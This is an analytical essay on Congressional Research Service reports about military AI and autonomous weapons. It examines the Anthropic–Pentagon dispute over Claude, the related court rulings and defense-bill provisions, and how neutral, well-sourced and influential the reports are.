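Besides the court news, the April version differs from CRS's first version of March 13 in several ways. Sayler removed Anthropic's statement that Claude was the only frontier model on DOD's classified systems and added references to three bills. Sayler also put the Maduro operation and Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibits inciting violence and developing weapons, in one sentence that begins with "Although," which makes readers more likely to see a conflict between the operation and the policy.

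Both versions offer the same three options "should Congress decide that more oversight is needed." Congress may codify the directive, which would turn a policy that DOD can revise alone into a law that only Congress can change. Codifying it would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, because the directive permits the weapons the company refused to support and does not address domestic surveillance. Congress may also require more notice, which would leave the decisions to DOD. Finally, it may restrict funds for autonomous weapons or for certain uses of AI models. Only this option could directly stop a use, including surveillance.

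The April version of the CRS report wrongly says that the D.C. Circuit undid a lower court's injunction when it denied Anthropic a stay on April 8, "thus undoing the lower court's injunction." Anthropic had gone to two courts because DOD relied on two separate legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend one of them while it heard the case. It had no power over the injunction, which came from California, where appeals go to the Ninth Circuit. In practice, though, the designation it left in place was enough to keep Claude out of DOD work.

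The other statement is that Congress "has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability." The FY2026 NDAA had already done so in its provisions on assessing AI models and on DeepSeek, which Sayler and Theohary describe in another CRS brief. Section 1544 of the FY2024 act, which Sayler describes in R46458, also requires DOD to stop using AI that does not meet DOD's framework for responsible AI until it can fix the problem, and reliability is one of the principles behind that framework. It would be more accurate to say that Congress had not set general rules on the military purposes AI models may serve. The April text also omits the new notice of waivers under section 1061, which Sayler had included in IF11150 less than four weeks earlier.

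### The dispute and the defense bill since April

The two court cases have had different outcomes so far. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic," according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted DOD's argument that built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of supply-chain risk the law covers. Lin's ruling remained in effect, and Anthropic was considering whether to seek further review.

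The technology trade association CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. None of the options in IN12669 deals with this power to exclude a supplier.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has taken up the option of codifying the directive. Its draft of the FY2027 NDAA, finished on June 10, would write the directive's review process and its standard of human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses and prohibit the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. At the same time, the committee urges DOD to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

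The draft goes beyond the directive by requiring that people be able to supervise a system and intervene or shut it down. If this requirement applies to every autonomous weapon, DOD may struggle to meet it where an enemy jams communications, which is where defenders of LAWS expect them to be most useful. The draft also relies on DOD's operational testing office to check that the weapons work, but DOD's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

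The House passed its own version of the NDAA in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the year's defense spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, cites the NDAA by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, so the new rules on autonomous weapons were still only a proposal when the committee issued the summary.

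## Who cites the reports, and how neutral they are

### Hearings, reprints and press coverage

In January 2020, Sayler testified in Arlington, Texas, before the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, or Helsinki Commission, a US government body of mostly legislators that monitors security and human rights in Europe. In the commission's transcript of the hearing, *AI, UAVs, Hypersonics, and Autonomous Systems* (2021), another witness, Southern Methodist University law professor Chris Jenks, def
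ined an autonomous weapon, "similar to Ms. Sayler," as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention.

Despite the shared definition, the members heard different answers. Sayler told them that the United States was "not known to be currently developing LAWS," and wrote in R45178 later that year that it had none in its inventory. Jenks said the United States and many other countries had fielded weapons with an autonomous mode since the early 1980s, mostly to stop incoming missiles, planes or boats. The two accounts are simplest to reconcile if a defensive weapon under human supervision does not count as a LAWS. Sayler's primer makes that distinction, but DOD defines human-supervised weapons as autonomous.

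Sayler's spoken wording was more careful than CRS's primer on US policy, which still denied any such development outright in September 2022.

Other public uses of the reports mostly repeat or summarize them. The website Eurasia Review reprinted the brief on international talks under Sayler's byline and labeled it "Analysis." The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, keeps a copy of R45178, the long report by Hoadley and Sayler. Aftergood announced the first version in 2018 as a survey of military uses of AI, DOD's spending and foreign competition. In 2019 Aftergood cited the report again, only for the fact that AI had no official definition.

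The trade site Army Recognition overstated the authority of Sayler's short primer on emerging technologies. The site's 2026 headline begins "U.S. Congress Signals," but CRS wrote the primer, and members of Congress do not vote on such texts.

### Why citations are weak evidence of influence

A member can use a CRS product without naming it. At the Texas hearing, Representative Colin Allred said he had read some of the testimony beforehand. He later asked about Chinese manufacturers that might export autonomous weapons to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, but did not give a source. The information could have come from Sayler's written statement, a committee briefing or a newspaper. CRS staff also advise members in confidence, so Sayler could have had much influence that citations don't show.

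Timing can also make a report seem more influential than it was. In 2016, the Defense Innovation Board proposed that DOD create an AI center. The April 2018 version of R45178, which Sayler later took over, noted that DOD had not acted on the proposal and that such a center could give Congress a single office to consult. DOD set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center two months later, so someone who knew only the 2018 dates might credit CRS for it.

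The same caution applies to the Anthropic dispute. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft codifying Directive 3000.09 about three months after Sayler listed that option, but the directive had existed since 2012, and the committee's staff could easily have thought of codifying it themselves.

Congress often acts first, and CRS describes the result. The 2020 version of R45178 lists tasks that the FY2019 and FY2020 defense acts had already given DOD, such as writing an AI education strategy for service members, and presents them as opportunities for oversight. When a member later asks about one of those tasks, the report may have usefully reminded the member of the law without having shaped it.

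### Two premises in R45178

In the November 2020 version, Sayler writes that Congress may need to understand rival AI programs "particularly because U.S. competitors may have fewer moral, legal, or ethical qualms" about military AI. The footnote cites *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study of China's military that Elsa Kania wrote for CNAS, the think tank where Sayler used to work. The study could support a claim about China, but "competitors" also includes Russia, the other country Sayler covers in that chapter.

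The 2018 version made a narrower claim, that the Chinese "may have fewer moral qualms about developing LAWS." It supported this by again citing Kania, who found that American writing on the subject was full of law and ethics, while few people in China had published on either. That is thin evidence, since people may have doubts that they cannot or do not publish, but legislators could at least judge it for themselves. By 2020 the report had extended the claim to several countries and to military AI in general, and no longer gave that reason.

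The 2020 chapter on Russia also leaves out a counterexample from the 2018 version, which reported that some people in Russia's armed forces and defense industry were reluctant to trust AI with battlefield decisions.

Sayler's defenders could point to the word "may" and to the footnote. They could add that the same chapter describes Chinese military culture as possibly resistant to autonomous systems, though because commanders mistrust subordinates, not because of ethics. Attribution is a good defense of most of R45178, where Sayler introduces disputed views with phrases such as "some analysts" or "critics," but it is a weaker defense here because the sentence has no such phrase and readers have to check the footnote to learn whose view it is.

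In the report's last sentence, Sayler writes that congressional action may be critical to having advanced technologies in place to support national security and "the continued efficacy of the U.S. military." The 2018 version ended on the need "to keep this technology pointed in a direction that preserves U.S. national security." Congress could follow that older advice by restraining a technology. In the newer sentence, Sayler includes "norms and standards" among the things Congress can affect, but she assumes that the armed forces should have the technology.

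The same outlook appears in R46458, a report Sayler started rather than inherited. Sayler opens its November 2022 summary by writing that members of Congress and Pentagon officials want to "keep pace with U.S. competitors," and that the US military has long relied on technological superiority to ensure its dominance. The first statement reports other people's aims, but the second is Sayler's own claim about history, and it makes falling behind sound dangerous before any analyst has argued that it is.

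A premise can be nonpartisan and still favor one policy over another. CRS works for the legislature that funds the US armed forces, and Republicans and Democrats both want those forces to be effective. But a member who would like the United States to give up some autonomous weapons may care just as much about national security, and would still have reason to question the report's last sentence.

### CNAS sources and Sayler's earlier articles

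The table shows how heavily R45178 relies on CNAS. It counts each numbered footnote once if it cites a CNAS publication, including short references such as "Ibid." The third row counts other footnotes that cite Paul Scharre, a CNAS analyst, for testimony, interviews, remarks or articles published elsewhere.

| | April 2018 (Hoadley and Lucas) | November 2020 (Sayler) |
|---|---|---|
| All footnotes | 218 | 262 |
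| Citing CNAS publications | 19 (8.7%) | 20 (7.6%) |
| Other footnotes citing Scharre | 13 | 12 |

The number of CNAS citations barely changed under Sayler, and their share fell slightly. The report already relied on CNAS when Hoadley and Lucas wrote it, so Sayler's earlier job there cannot explain how that reliance began, though it could help explain why Sayler kept it.

The 20 footnotes that cite CNAS in 2020 refer to only five works. Thirteen cite Kania's study, mostly in the chapter on China, and the other seven cite the remaining four works. A 2017 study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center appears in 11 footnotes. CNAS was an obvious place to look for work on military AI in those years, so 20 footnotes do not by themselves suggest favoritism. But if Kania was wrong about China, much of the China chapter would be wrong too.

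One of the CNAS works is a 2015 introduction to autonomy in weapons by Scharre and Michael Horowitz. Both had written with Sayler, according to the publication list on the CNAS profile page. The author note in R45178 gives Sayler's CRS title but does not mention CNAS. Disclosing Sayler's earlier job there would have let readers weigh these sources.

Sayler's signed articles from that time are openly argumentative. In May 2016, Sayler and Scharre argued in Defense One's *The B-21 Bomber Should Be Unmanned on Day 1* that the Air Force's new stealth bomber should be able to fly without a crew when it entered service around 2025, and that dropping or delaying the option would be "a grave mistake." They said that without pilots to tire, a bomber could stay in the air for days with refueling and wait near enemy territory for a mobile missile launcher to appear. They also argued that the extra cost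 would be small, because many aircraft already had advanced autopilots, and automated landings would reduce pilot training and wear on the airframe.

The article is evidence that Sayler once favored faster adoption of uncrewed aircraft, but not that Sayler favored LAWS as DOD defines them. Sayler and Scharre wrote that fully automating human decisions in combat was neither feasible nor necessary, and that pilots in other aircraft would keep command of the mission. They also noted that the Air Force had ruled out nuclear missions without a crew aboard. Under Directive 3000.09, a bomber that flies itself but attacks only targets that people have chosen would be semi-autonomous.

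One of its arguments does appear in R45178. Sayler and Scharre thought the main obstacle was the Air Force's own culture, and the 2020 report warns that the services may reject AI that threatens the hardware or missions they favor. The idea probably came from CNAS through Scharre rather than Sayler. Most of the sentence containing the warning was already in the 2018 version, and the footnote cites a conversation CRS had with Scharre in September 2017.

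Sayler's vocabulary links the B-21 article to R45178 more clearly. The article mostly calls aircraft "inhabited" or "uninhabited," while the 2018 version of R45178 mostly uses "manned," "unmanned" and "remotely piloted." By 2020 many of these had become "inhabited" and "uninhabited," and someone had even replaced "manned" with "[inhabited]" in a quotation about a Russian ground robot. The edits don't favor any policy, but they suggest that Sayler revised the text closely, which makes it harder to assume Sayler never noticed the sentences that remained.

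### Official definitions and the case for a ban

R45178 states that it cites official US government documents for definitions where possible. For autonomous weapons, it cites DOD Directive 3000.09. The practical case for this is strong because DOD's definition, unlike one from a campaign group or a university, determines which weapons go through senior review.

Staying close to the directive also corrected a serious mistake in CRS's 2018 version, which stated that "DOD has delayed LAWS development indefinitely on moral grounds" and described DOD's policy as a prohibition. The directive did not ban the weapons. By November 2020, Sayler's text stated that no law prohibited developing them and described the review process. Sayler's primer now corrects the same error in news reports of a US ban.

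In the 2018 version, CRS told legislators that one of the more contentious debates in military AI was how to define "meaningful human control." The 2020 version drops that sentence and does not use the phrase. CRS could have kept the sentence about the dispute while using DOD's definition as the binding one.

The reports raise the possibility of a ban with Congress. In its November 2022 primer, the Congressional Research Service (2022) asked whether the United States should support the status quo, propose a political declaration, or "advocate regulation of or a ..." In the March 2026 version, the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that organizations are calling for regulation or a ban "due to ethical concerns." The brief on international talks explains supporters' reasons for a ban at length.

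Legislators see more or less of the case for a ban depending on which CRS product they read. The 2020 version of R45178 mentions little more than "ethical considerations" on the supporters' side, but it explains the critics' argument that strict controls on anything that might be adapted for lethal use could hold back other military and even commercial technology. The word "ethical" also understates the supporters' case, which rests partly on the law of war.

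Sayler's wording before the Helsinki Commission slightly favored the case for LAWS. Sayler said that "some analysts have noted" that LAWS could strike more accurately, while supporters of a ban had concerns about a "perceived" lack of accountability and a "perceived" inability to comply with the law of war. "Noted" usually implies that a claim is true, and "perceived" that it may not be, yet both claims were predictions about weapons that Sayler treated as not yet in use. One spoken statement is not much evidence, but such wording can tilt a debate even when a witness recommends nothing and doesn't mean to influence it.

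### Neutrality and withheld judgment

Later in the hearing, Representative Ron Wright asked all three witnesses which technology frightened them most. Jenks chose drones that could follow people everywhere. William Inboden, a historian and former White House official, chose weapons entirely outside human control. Sayler would not choose, saying, "I would hesitate to say that any specific technology is inherently bad." Sayler thought the dangers depended on how people used a technology and what rules they had in place.

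Many people who want a ban would disagree with that answer, even though it sounds like an abstention. They think it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, however carefully an army uses it. But if Sayler had named autonomous weapons, campaigners could have quoted a CRS analyst in support of a ban, and members on the other side might have trusted the next report less. CRS managers have long defended the agency's rules on these grounds. An analyst has to be useful to members who disagree with each other, and one known for taking sides may not be.

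Louis Fisher, a specialist in the separation of powers who worked at CRS for more than three decades, thought the rule had gone too far. He argued that analysts should be nonpartisan but still state a conclusion when the evidence supports one. Kevin Kosar, who left CRS after 11 years, wrote in the *Washington Monthly* in 2015 that pressure from a partisan Congress had limited how plainly analysts could write.

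Their worry has a well-known precedent. In September 2012, CRS withdrew a report by the economist Thomas Hungerford after Senate Republicans objected to its methods and wording. Hungerford had found that cuts in top tax rates since 1945 appeared to be associated with a growing concentration of income at the top, but not with faster economic growth. CRS reissued the report that December with the same main conclusions. Hungerford had not recommended a tax rate, but he got into trouble over a finding that one party disliked. An analyst who saw this would have had a reason to write fewer findings.

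There is no comparable episode in the public record of Sayler's reports, and military AI does not divide the parties as neatly as taxes do. Fisher's argument still applies to the reports, because some of the questions they leave open are factual. One is whether the defensive weapons Jenks described meet DOD's definition of an autonomous weapon. Sayler could use the directive to answer that for each system without telling Congress whether to buy more of them. Another is whether Chinese officials really have fewer ethical doubts than American ones, although answering that would take much more research.

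The pressure on CRS may now come from outside Congress as well. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, whose office appoints the director of CRS. The White House named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, to replace her temporarily, but Robert Newlen, the library's own deputy, continued as acting librarian. Had Blanche taken over, an executive branch official would have run the staff who advise Congress, often in confidence, on overseeing the executive branch. Sayler's work does not seem to have become more timid since. The 2026 note on Anthropic covers a dispute in which the president was personally involved, and it still includes restricting DOD's funds as an option for Congress.
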